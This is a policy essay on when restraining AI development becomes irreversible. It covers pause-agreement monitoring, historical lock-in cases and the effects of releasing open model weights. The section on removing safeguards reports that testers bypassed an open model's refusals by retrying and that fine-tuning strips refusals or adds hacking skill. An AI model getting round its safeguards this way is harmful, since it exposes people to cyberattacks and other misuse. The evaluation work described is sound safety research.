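Barnett concludes that "there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return". Officials can count known chips and estimate algorithmic progress, but nobody knows how many untracked chips or how much progress would make restraint infeasible. Nor does anyone know what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, or how to tell whether a system could develop a dangerous successor by itself. Barnett therefore recommends acting early.

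*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have both paused AI development, with one six months behind the other. If the country that is behind secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. But both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme started in month 24 of the pause would need only 5.74 months to catch up, so the leader would have less time to detect it and respond.

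As the time available for a response shrinks, each country needs more monitoring to deter the other from cheating. Let w be the number of months available for a response, and m the expected number of detections per month if a country cheats. In Gan's example, deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w, where 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. Monitoring costs money, and the countries gain too little from the pause to pay for more than 0.0556 detections per month. They can therefore sustain the pause only while w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. It falls to that length at month 18.9.

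Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the first day. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values the model assigns to survival and strategic control. The model is therefore of little use for forecasting the date, but more useful for showing that a pause can become harder to sustain even if everyone complies. It also suggests that the window would shrink more slowly if countries stopped adding chips. Scher and colleagues note that if countries dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a milder regime so that people could keep using existing AI.

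### How much weight the ratings can bear

Barnett's ratings are his own judgement. He does not define "difficult" or "almost impossible" in terms of cost, time or probability, and other experts might well rate some pathways differently. For example, his table rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, while his text says widespread proliferation might be "effectively irreversible".

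The ratings also seem to combine two questions: whether anyone can undo a development, and whether governments can regain control despite it. Nobody can make researchers forget a published method, whether it improves distributed training or makes algorithms more efficient. Yet Barnett rates advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse and gains in algorithmic efficiency as almost impossible to reverse, perhaps because governments could respond to distributed training with stricter rules on small clusters. A government deciding what to prevent first would need separate answers to the two questions.

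All 15 ratings also assume a regime built on training limits. Barnett says that his analysis is less useful to governments that would accept lower levels of assurance, such as those relying on legal liability or company reports. Such governments could still regulate companies at home after losing the ability to enforce a global limit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They would not need a treaty, but they would still need to see what their rivals were building. The spread of chips and cheaper training would therefore weaken that form of restraint too.

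### Objections to restraint itself

Some critics doubt that governments ever had much ability to restrain AI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that data, algorithms, chips and talent are spread across the world economy, and that inspectors cannot examine a model as they would a reactor. It points out that after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year. Barnett's regime would have inspectors monitor chips rather than interpret models, which answers part of this objection. A phone chip is also weak evidence that a country can make AI chips in large numbers. But the example shows that when governments try to exploit a concentrated supply chain, they can cause it to start spreading.

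Others expect countries to cheat or refuse to join. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes a warning from the think tank AEI that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Advocates of a treaty largely agree, and Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only six months. Whether a mutual pause could last depends on what each side expects to gain by breaking it.

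In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that breaking an agreement to hold back might not be worthwhile. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has reason to race too. If the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may outweigh any advantage from winning. Mutual restraint could then be stable without either side being altruistic, although a government that doesn't believe in the danger would have no reason to hold back. Gan's model instead assumes that each country would gain by cheating undetected. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a formal analysis to show that self-interest can favour a moratorium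 under some conditions, but suggests that the scope for one currently looks limited.

Carlsmith supports building the capacity for restraint but doubts that restraint could last for decades, because states can hide algorithmic research much more easily than data centres. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a secret project with 1% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about four and a half years. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could still prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. There may therefore be no single point of no return, since governments may lose the ability to sustain a thirty-year halt long before they lose the ability to sustain a three-year one.

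Even a feasible halt might do harm. Verifying that no one is doing secret research could require frightening levels of surveillance, and an international body that controlled AI development might concentrate power. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. A halt would also delay the benefits of safe AI. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a delay of more than a few years would rarely be worthwhile for people alive today. Carlsmith replies that future generations count too, and estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks such a reduction is easy to achieve for the first few years but perhaps not for decades.

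Scher and colleagues respond to the concern about concentrated power by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This comparison depends on superintelligence arriving soon and obeying whoever builds it. But Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in as medium under both a halt and continued light regulation.

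People who oppose a halt could still want governments to be able to impose one. Barnett's immediate proposals include locating AI chips, developing ways to monitor them and requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities, none of which would stop a training run. But the concern about power applies to some extent even without a halt, because a government could use this monitoring to favour some developers or suppress others.

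## How earlier technologies became entrenched, and which were removed

Barnett's advice to restrain AI early faces what policy researchers call the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they cannot foresee most of its effects until it is widely used. By then firms have invested in it and users have built habits around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

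The reversal cost C therefore starts low and rises. The highest cost a government would accept, W, depends on how much harm it expects, and early on it may have no reason to expect any. But W may exceed C once evidence of harm arrives, and a good substitute can lower C, so the dilemma does not imply that every technology passes a point of no return.

### A race between two technologies

The economist Brian Arthur offered the best-known explanation of why leaving a technology gets harder. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes two technologies, A and B, that do the same job. Each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because experience leads to better versions. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, choose once and never switch.

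Suppose buyers choose between technologies A and B. Each buyer values their favourite 10 units more than the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Someone who prefers B will still choose B when A is slightly ahead. Once A leads by 20 adopters, that lead adds 0.5 × 20 = 10 to A's relative value, which cancels out the preference. If buyers settle ties in favour of the leader, the next person who prefers B chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards. The reverse happens if B gets 20 ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical summary of the model, calls such a threshold "a point of no return".

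Between the barriers, each buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If P(x) is the chance that A eventually wins from a lead of x, then P(x) must be the average of P(x + 1) and P(x − 1). P therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at a lead of −20 to 1 at a lead of 20, so P(x) = (x + 20)/40. A lead of 10 gives A a 75% chance of winning. If each adopter adds only 0.25, the barriers lie at −40 and 40, and the same lead gives A a chance of (10 + 40)/80, or 62.5%.

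| A's current lead | Chance that A wins if each adopter adds 0.5 | Chance if each adds 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% |
| 30 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

The decisive lead can be small. If two technologies start level and the barrier is a lead of 20 users, it takes an average of 20², or 400, buyers to reach it. If it takes exactly 400, the winner has 210 users and the loser 190, so a technology with 52.5% of the market has already won. If the barrier is a lead of 40, the average is 1,600 buyers.

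Someone watching sales could know A's exact lead without knowing where the barrier was. Until A or B reaches a barrier, every buyer chooses their natural favourite, whether each adopter adds 0.5 or 0.25. The sales figures show only that the added value has not yet been large enough to change anyone's choice. The first visible sign that A has reached its barrier is a person who prefers B but buys A, and by then A has won. A statistical test of sales therefore could not give advance warning. An observer would have to measure the added value directly, perhaps by estimating how fast each technology improves with use, while few people have used either.

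In the model, delay also raises the cost of reversal. When A's lead has reached 100, a subsidy for B must exceed 40 per buyer to attract people who naturally prefer B, and 60 to attract everyone. Both figures rise by 0.5 with each further sale of A. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier paper on the same model, concludes that small subsidies have no effect after lock-in, while large ones may drive out the dominant technology. Arthur thought a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset, but acknowledged that a technology's eventual value may be hard to judge then.

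The economist Robin Cowan's 1987 thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, models a central authority that chooses which technology everyone uses in each period and learns from the results. The authority does better on average than a free market, but it may still end up with the inferior technology. If technologies improve with use, the authority eventually knows that it will use only one of them from then on, whereas without such improvement it never reaches that point. Cowan's simulations also suggested that faster learning brings lock-in sooner and makes a bad choice more likely. This is a problem for AI policy because fast improvement also makes people want to adopt a system quickly.

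### Where the model is too tidy

The barriers are sharp because Arthur gave the buyers only two sets of preferences. He noted that if preferences varied more widely, people would switch to the leader gradually as its lead grew. *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking* (2008) instead draws each buyer's preference from a bell curve to study when lock-in occurs. With preferences spread this way, a few people with very strong preferences might keep choosing the losing technology long after most buyers had abandoned it. Arthur also pointed out that both technologies can survive if the benefits of extra adopters run out.

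The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made a more serious objection, which Douglas Puffert reviews in his survey *Path Dependence*. They argued that people who can foresee a bad outcome have a reason to prevent it. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. Everyone chooses A, although after 90 adoptions A is worth 19 and B would have been worth 31. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first, then raise the price once it had become the better product.

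Puffert replies that this requires foresight, which people often lack when a technology is new. Buyers and sellers of A may all think it will remain the better choice. Arthur also assumed that nobody owned either technology. AI companies own their models and can sell access at a loss, so they can use Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy. But a company can use the same tactic to get a worse product past the barrier.

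### The keyboard dispute

Economists have argued over lock-in mainly through the example of the QWERTY keyboard layout. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to the inventor Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Replacing them all at the original price of $125 each would have cost about $625,000.

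In David's account, the later commitment to QWERTY lay mostly in typists' training. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists who knew the layout, and new typists learned it because offices had the machines. Changing keyboards became cheaper for makers of other typewriters, while retraining typists remained expensive, so it paid manufacturers to adopt QWERTY even as better engineering removed the original reason for it. David dated the lock-in to the mid-1890s.

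David's explanation combined three conditions: the machine and the typist's skill had to match, each became more useful as the layout spread, and the investment in learning it was hard to recover. He described the result as standardisation on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited wartime US Navy experiments with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. These appeared to show that the extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

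*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concluded that QWERTY was about as good as any alternative. In a Navy study, fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard raised their speed from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while eighteen who trained further on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four, which hid part of the QWERTY group's improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis also cited a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, had run the experiment himself. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in *Reason*, describes how many libraries failed to produce the study before they found a copy with an organisation called Dvorak International.

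A government study from the mid-1950s found the opposite. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training on the Dvorak layout, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than a matched group that received extra QWERTY training. Puffert reports that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman nonetheless puts QWERTY about 10% behind the alternatives, while Liebowitz and Margolis cite estimates of 2% to 6%.

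If switching from QWERTY saved 10% of typing time and retraining took 100 hours, a typist would need roughly 1,000 hours of work to recover the time. At 2% it would take 5,000 hours. A professional might reasonably switch in the first case, while someone who types for half an hour a day would need more than five years to break even. Changing the layout on a modern computer costs almost nothing, so the cost of new machines no longer explains why so few people switch. QWERTY's survival might show that users are trapped, or just that they would gain little by switching.

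The evidence against Dvorak's keyboard does not settle how QWERTY won. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about who taught typists in the early years. They showed that rival machines won speed contests and that manufacturers could have offered their own training, but not that manufacturers did so. Kay (2013) defends the layout more directly in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, arguing that QWERTY and its French and German variants were efficient solutions to the problems their users faced.

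In 1890, nobody could have compared QWERTY with the Dvorak keyboard, which did not exist yet, but typewriter makers had other layouts. One was the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that are enough to write over 70% of English words. A careful observer might have seen that training was concentrating on QWERTY, but it would have been harder to tell whether this would prove costly. Economists were still arguing about that a century later.

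### Reactors and railways

Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons, dominate nuclear power. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate instead, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Cowan argued in 1990 that the light-water design prevailed because engineers had already developed it for American submarines, and because the US government was in a hurry to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology during the Cold War. Each new plant then gave engineers more experience with the design, which made it the sensible choice for the next one.

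Prices helped too. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse offered American utilities complete plants at a fixed price. The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) credits these contracts with reducing uncertainty and winning both companies their first full-scale commercial orders. Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a promising technology to do something similar, but Cowan believed these contracts promoted a design that may have been inferior.

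Other reactor designs might have become better than light-water reactors if they had received as much development, but a utility in 1963 had little means of knowing. Nobody was going to spend the money to find out, and every further light-water plant made the comparison less fair. The design's advantage also spread to other countries. France abandoned its own gas-cooled line for light-water reactors in 1969, and Britain later chose one for Sizewell B.

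This lock-in applied to the type of reactor, not to nuclear power as a whole. Germany, for example, shut its last three nuclear plants in April 2023. A government may therefore be able to abandon a technology entirely, even when electricity companies that want a new reactor have little choice of type.

Puffert describes a clearer example of a costly arrangement that people eventually undid: the small coal wagons that British railways still used in the mid-twentieth century. The problem was known as early as 1915, when the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the wagons. Later research estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a 24% return on the investment. But the cost of switching depended heavily on who owned the wagons. Many belonged to collieries and other firms, and regulations obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay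 compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. After the Second World War, the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared.

Railway track widths show that agreeing on a standard is much easier before networks grow. George Stephenson adopted a width of 4 feet 8½ inches from the mine tramways where he had worked, and over half of the world's railways now use it. Other builders chose different widths for local lines because they did not foresee long-distance traffic. By the 1870s, North America had six widths in common use, but its railways agreed on a standard fairly quickly once they wanted to exchange trains. Spain kept its own width. Spanish engineers have known for decades what the incompatibility costs, but conversion is still expensive, and Puffert cites a figure of $5 billion.

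### Counting emissions in advance

Fossil fuels combine many of these sources of entrenchment. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argued that power stations, vehicles, companies and public institutions had developed together in ways that favoured coal, oil and gas. He called this combination a "techno-institutional complex" and argued that it could block cleaner technologies even when they had economic advantages. A government that wants to close a coal plant may therefore meet opposition from the plant's owner, its workers and local officials who rely on its taxes, and may also have to adapt a grid built around it.

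For fossil-fuel equipment, researchers can estimate part of the commitment before its effects occur. Committed emissions are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if people use it normally until it wears out. A one-gigawatt coal plant running 60% of the time generates about 5.3 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emits about 4.7 million tonnes a year. If the plant has 40 years left, its committed emissions are about 190 million tonnes, and closing it after 20 years would avoid half of them.

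Steven Davis and colleagues added up such figures for the whole world in 2010 and got 496 billion tonnes. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (2019), by Dan Tong and colleagues, estimated 658 billion tonnes from existing infrastructure and another 188 billion from power plants proposed or under construction. The total of 846 billion exceeded the 420 to 580 billion tonnes that the world could still emit for a 50% to 66% chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. The IPCC's 2022 assessment gave similar figures, about 660 billion tonnes for existing infrastructure and 850 billion with planned projects included.

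Tong and colleagues put committed emissions from existing infrastructure at between 226 and 1,479 billion tonnes. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how long owners will keep their plants or how hard they will run them. Owners choose both, and a carbon price, cheaper solar panels or a closure order can shorten a plant's life. Committed emissions therefore measure what will happen by default, and the point of no return may lie well beyond them. The measure is still useful because it estimates the emissions from a new plant before construction starts. A government that knows the remaining carbon budget can see that approving another plant means closing an old one early or missing the target.

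Analysts could make a similar calculation for the power stations and data centres that AI companies are building, based on their expected life and electricity use. But it would leave out harms that come from changing how other industries work. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) includes path dependence among the mechanisms that could amplify AI's environmental harm, and proposes making assessments of such risks a condition of large-scale deployment. Before deployment is the right time to assess them, but the calculation is much harder than for a coal plant, which has a nameplate capacity and a typical lifespan, because no comparable figures exist for an office's reliance on AI.

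### Lead, which people knew to be a poison

Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology as opening a door that people decide whether to go through. People have also abandoned several technologies after adopting them, though often much later.

In 1921, Thomas Midgley and other researchers at General Motors discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and the US Surgeon General called a conference the following May. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the harm would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and government noticed. Sales stopped for several months but resumed in 1926, after a government committee found no good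 grounds for a ban and recommended further study.

Henderson described Collingridge's dilemma in 1925, 55 years before Collingridge did. Nobody had yet shown what small amounts of lead in the air did to children, but that gap in the evidence explains only part of the delay. Lead was a known poison, workers had died making the lead additive, and engineers knew that alcohol could also prevent knocking.

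The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first rules to reduce the lead in petrol in 1973. Health research had advanced by then, but carmakers also had a practical reason to want unleaded fuel, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants. From July 1974 large filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol, and most 1975 models required it. Older cars could keep using leaded fuel until their owners scrapped them, so much of the transition happened through normal car replacement and did not require anyone to give up a working vehicle.

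The EPA also let refineries trade lead allowances, so those that could cut lead cheaply did so first. In 1985 it ordered a reduction from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 by the start of 1986, at an estimated cost to refiners of about $600 million that year. A US ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in July 2021, nearly a century after the first sale. Ending sales did not reverse the harm lead had already done to children's brains.

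### CFCs, which seemed safe

Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators in 1928. They did not burn and were not poisonous, so they were much safer than the gases they replaced. Nobody at the time had reason to suspect what they would do in the upper atmosphere. Scientists could not measure them in ordinary air until the chemist James Lovelock built a detector that was sensitive enough, which he used on an Atlantic voyage in 1971 and 1972.

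In a 1974 paper, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that sunlight would break CFCs apart high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when substitutes for that use were already available. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and electronics cleaning. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

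Governments then tightened the treaty as substitutes improved. In 1990 they agreed that rich countries would end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to switch. The treaty also restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and some of them expected to sell the replacements.

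The treaty on CFCs came 13 years after the scientific warning, whereas the EPA's first limits on lead came almost half a century after the 1925 conference. Yet people in the 1920s had far more reason to worry about lead. In Collingridge's dilemma, knowledge arrives too late, but these two cases suggest that people's ability to act on knowledge matters at least as much as when they get it. For CFCs, they had substitutes, few producers and a treaty that made cheating unattractive.

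Compliance with the ban on CFCs was unusually easy to check because escaped CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere. In 2018, researchers reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, based partly on air measurements in Hawaii, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Inspectors have no equivalent method for AI, since a secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

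Countries could stop emitting CFCs long before the ozone layer could recover, because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. By waiting until they saw the damage in 1985, people had already committed the world to decades more of it.

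### Huawei, which had ready substitutes

Removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei is more like replacing an AI supplier, because rivals such as Ericsson and Nokia already sold equivalent equipment. The worry was that China's government might use Huawei to spy on or disrupt foreign networks. BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, chose Huawei as a supplier in 2005. British officials knew enough by 2010 to set up a centre to examine Huawei's equipment, and a US congressional committee publicly warned against the company in 2012.

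In January 2020, Britain decided to limit Huawei to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei's future products, and in July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year. It gave them until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks. Ministers estimated that Britain's restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

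The cost and disruption of removing Huawei's equipment depended on the deadline. BT told members of Parliament that removing all of it within three years would cause blackouts for customers, because engineers would have to take masts out of service to replace it. With seven years, operators could do much of the work when equipment was due for replacement anyway. A single estimate of the cost of reversal would hide this difference. Britain could remove the equipment by 2027 with acceptable cost and disruption, but probably not by 2021, so it had already passed the point of no return for an emergency withdrawal.

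The US Congress required small carriers that took federal subsidies to remove Huawei equipment, and in December 2020 provided $1.9 billion for replacements. By 2022, approved claims totaled about $5 billion, and the regulator could cover only about 40% of each. Some rural carriers warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress did not supply the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024. Carriers knew what to remove and what to buy instead, but for two years many could not afford to finish the work.

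The first estimate of the American cost was too low by more than half, even though engineers could count every mast. A government estimating the cost of removing AI from its offices would also have to account for habits and skills, which no one inventories.

### Which cases people remember

Economists studied QWERTY and light-water reactors because those technologies had become dominant and stayed that way. David acknowledged that his account of QWERTY did not establish how much of the world worked the same way. If 10 of 100 entrenched technologies were practically impossible to leave, and historians wrote about all 10 but only two of the other 90, their readers would find lock-in in 10 of 12 cases, or 83%, when the true rate was 10%.

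Liebowitz and Margolis select in the opposite direction, listing technologies that lost their dominance. In the Reason article, they point out that personal computers replaced mainframes and that Windows replaced DOS, an earlier operating system. These examples show that an established technology can lose, but not how often this happens. Leaded petrol and CFCs are also famous partly because governments succeeded in removing them, so the conditions that made removal easier may be less common among harmful technologies in general.

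The result also depends on when the study is done. A history of lock-in written in 1970 would surely have included leaded petrol, which nearly every American car used and which had survived a public health scare 45 years earlier. British coal wagons would have been a good example in 1940. A technology that looks permanent today may later be removed, as leaded petrol was after the introduction of the catalytic converter, and one that has so far escaped lock-in may need only a few more adopters to become locked in.

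To estimate how often AI systems become impossible to remove, researchers would have to choose a sample before knowing what happened to it. They could list every AI system that a government's departments use this year, record the expected cost of removing each one, and check on all of them at fixed intervals. Such a study would also include the systems that officials quietly replaced, which historians rarely study. It would take years, and by then officials would already have made many of the decisions it was meant to inform.

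## What happens after model weights are released

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it passes the point of no return once somebody outside its control has a complete copy, which can happen within minutes of the upload. Nobody has to estimate that point. How much harm will follow is uncertain, and it depends partly on how soon people could have downloaded a similar model from someone else.

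### Why a recall fails

In 2023, Meta lost control of the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, without publishing them. It announced the models on 24 February and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the files. In a torrent, downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. It sent takedown notices to websites, including one over a download tool on GitHub, but people kept sharing the files. Within weeks, programmers had the smallest version running on laptops. Nobody could undo the leak, although it mattered less as better open models replaced LLaMA. Meta let almost anyone download the next version that July.

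A recall would work only if every holder deleted their copy. Suppose 1,000 people hold copies and each deletes theirs with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that no copy remains is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000, and on average ten copies survive. Even a 50% chance of removing every copy would require each holder's probability of refusing to be at most about 1 in 1,400. The holders' decisions would not be independent, since a threat of prosecution might persuade many of them at once. But one determined person could still ignore the recall and make new copies.

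Nobody knows how many holders a popular model has. Hosting sites count downloads, but one download may sit unused while another supplies a whole company. A partial recall could still reduce casual misuse but would do little about the few people with a strong reason to keep the file.

Limits on hardware would not stop people from running released models. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in 2026, has 320 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so five chips can hold the model with some room to work. The treaty that Barnett and his colleagues propose would let anyone keep 16 H100s. Smaller models can run on a consumer graphics card, and a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that such models match the performance of the best models within a year.

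Even if every copy of a model's weights could be recalled, whatever people had already built from them would remain. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines trained its open model Inkling partly on data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Deleting every copy of Kimi K2.5 would not remove whatever Inkling had learned from that data.

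Governments also build on open models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their approach, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both.

Aspen Digital reports that open models now handle most of the text that AI products process, citing usage rankings from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers may use open models more than other businesses do, because they chose a service built for switching between models. But the figure suggests that a recall would also disrupt a lot of legitimate work.

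A developer can withdraw a hosted model with a single decision. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog said the government "effectively withdrew a technology globally" with a secret letter. A letter could not have withdrawn LLaMA in this way, because its weights had already been released.

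### Removing the safeguards

A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, screen requests with separate filters and ban users. Once it publishes the weights, it can rely only on safeguards inside the model, mainly training that makes the model decline harmful requests.

Government testers have found the safeguards on open models weak in practice. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the hacking abilities of two leading open models in 2026 and found that safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in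 the comparison.

Further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, even if it refused them reliably before. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reviews research showing that refusals are shallow and can depend on a single pattern in the model's internal activity and on the first few words of its answer. Researchers learned this by studying open weights directly, but access to the weights also made the weakness easier to exploit.

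Further training can also give a published model new abilities. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from additional training. According to Z.ai's description of *GLM-5.3*, it scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting security flaws, and its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Anyone with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar training on GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore has to consider what others could train it to do, and Z.ai's surprise suggests that even the people doing the training can misjudge this.

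Researchers are looking for safeguards that survive such changes. The most developed approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and later training has less to restore. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained this way resisted extensive further training on the missing subject without losing unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Thinking Machines Lab adds that a strong reasoner might work out what the developers had filtered out, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge. This seems a particular problem for hacking, which draws on the same programming skill that makes a model useful.

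Other researchers are trying to make models unlearn dangerous knowledge after training, or to build them from separable parts. AISI judges that no current approach guarantees safety, but that a combination could reduce the risk. Testing can't guarantee safety either, because it covers only known attacks. If someone later invents a better attack, a developer can update a hosted model but can't fix the copies on other people's machines.

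### How far open models trail

AISI measured the gap between open and closed models by finding which older closed model each open one performed like. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of them, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it comes from fewer tests and a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

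CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also imply a gap of about four months in hacking and about six months in overall ability. Epoch AI estimates the overall gap with an index that combines many tests.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
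| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing, but it ran its tests too early to show whether open models could match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. GLM-5.3, a stronger open model than those AISI tested, was still 6 to 7 months behind in Epoch AI's estimate for October. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single number hides which abilities the models cover.

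The gap also doesn't account for price. AISI estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model.

The gap gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. How much one company's decision to publish speeds up access depends on when someone else would release an open model of similar strength, so the gap doesn't measure it.

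This interval can be much shorter. DeepSeek published V3.2 on 1 December 2025, and it scores 146.5 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2, on 27 January 2026. V3.2 will exist indefinitely, but its publication apparently gave users that level of ability only 57 days earlier than they would otherwise have had it.

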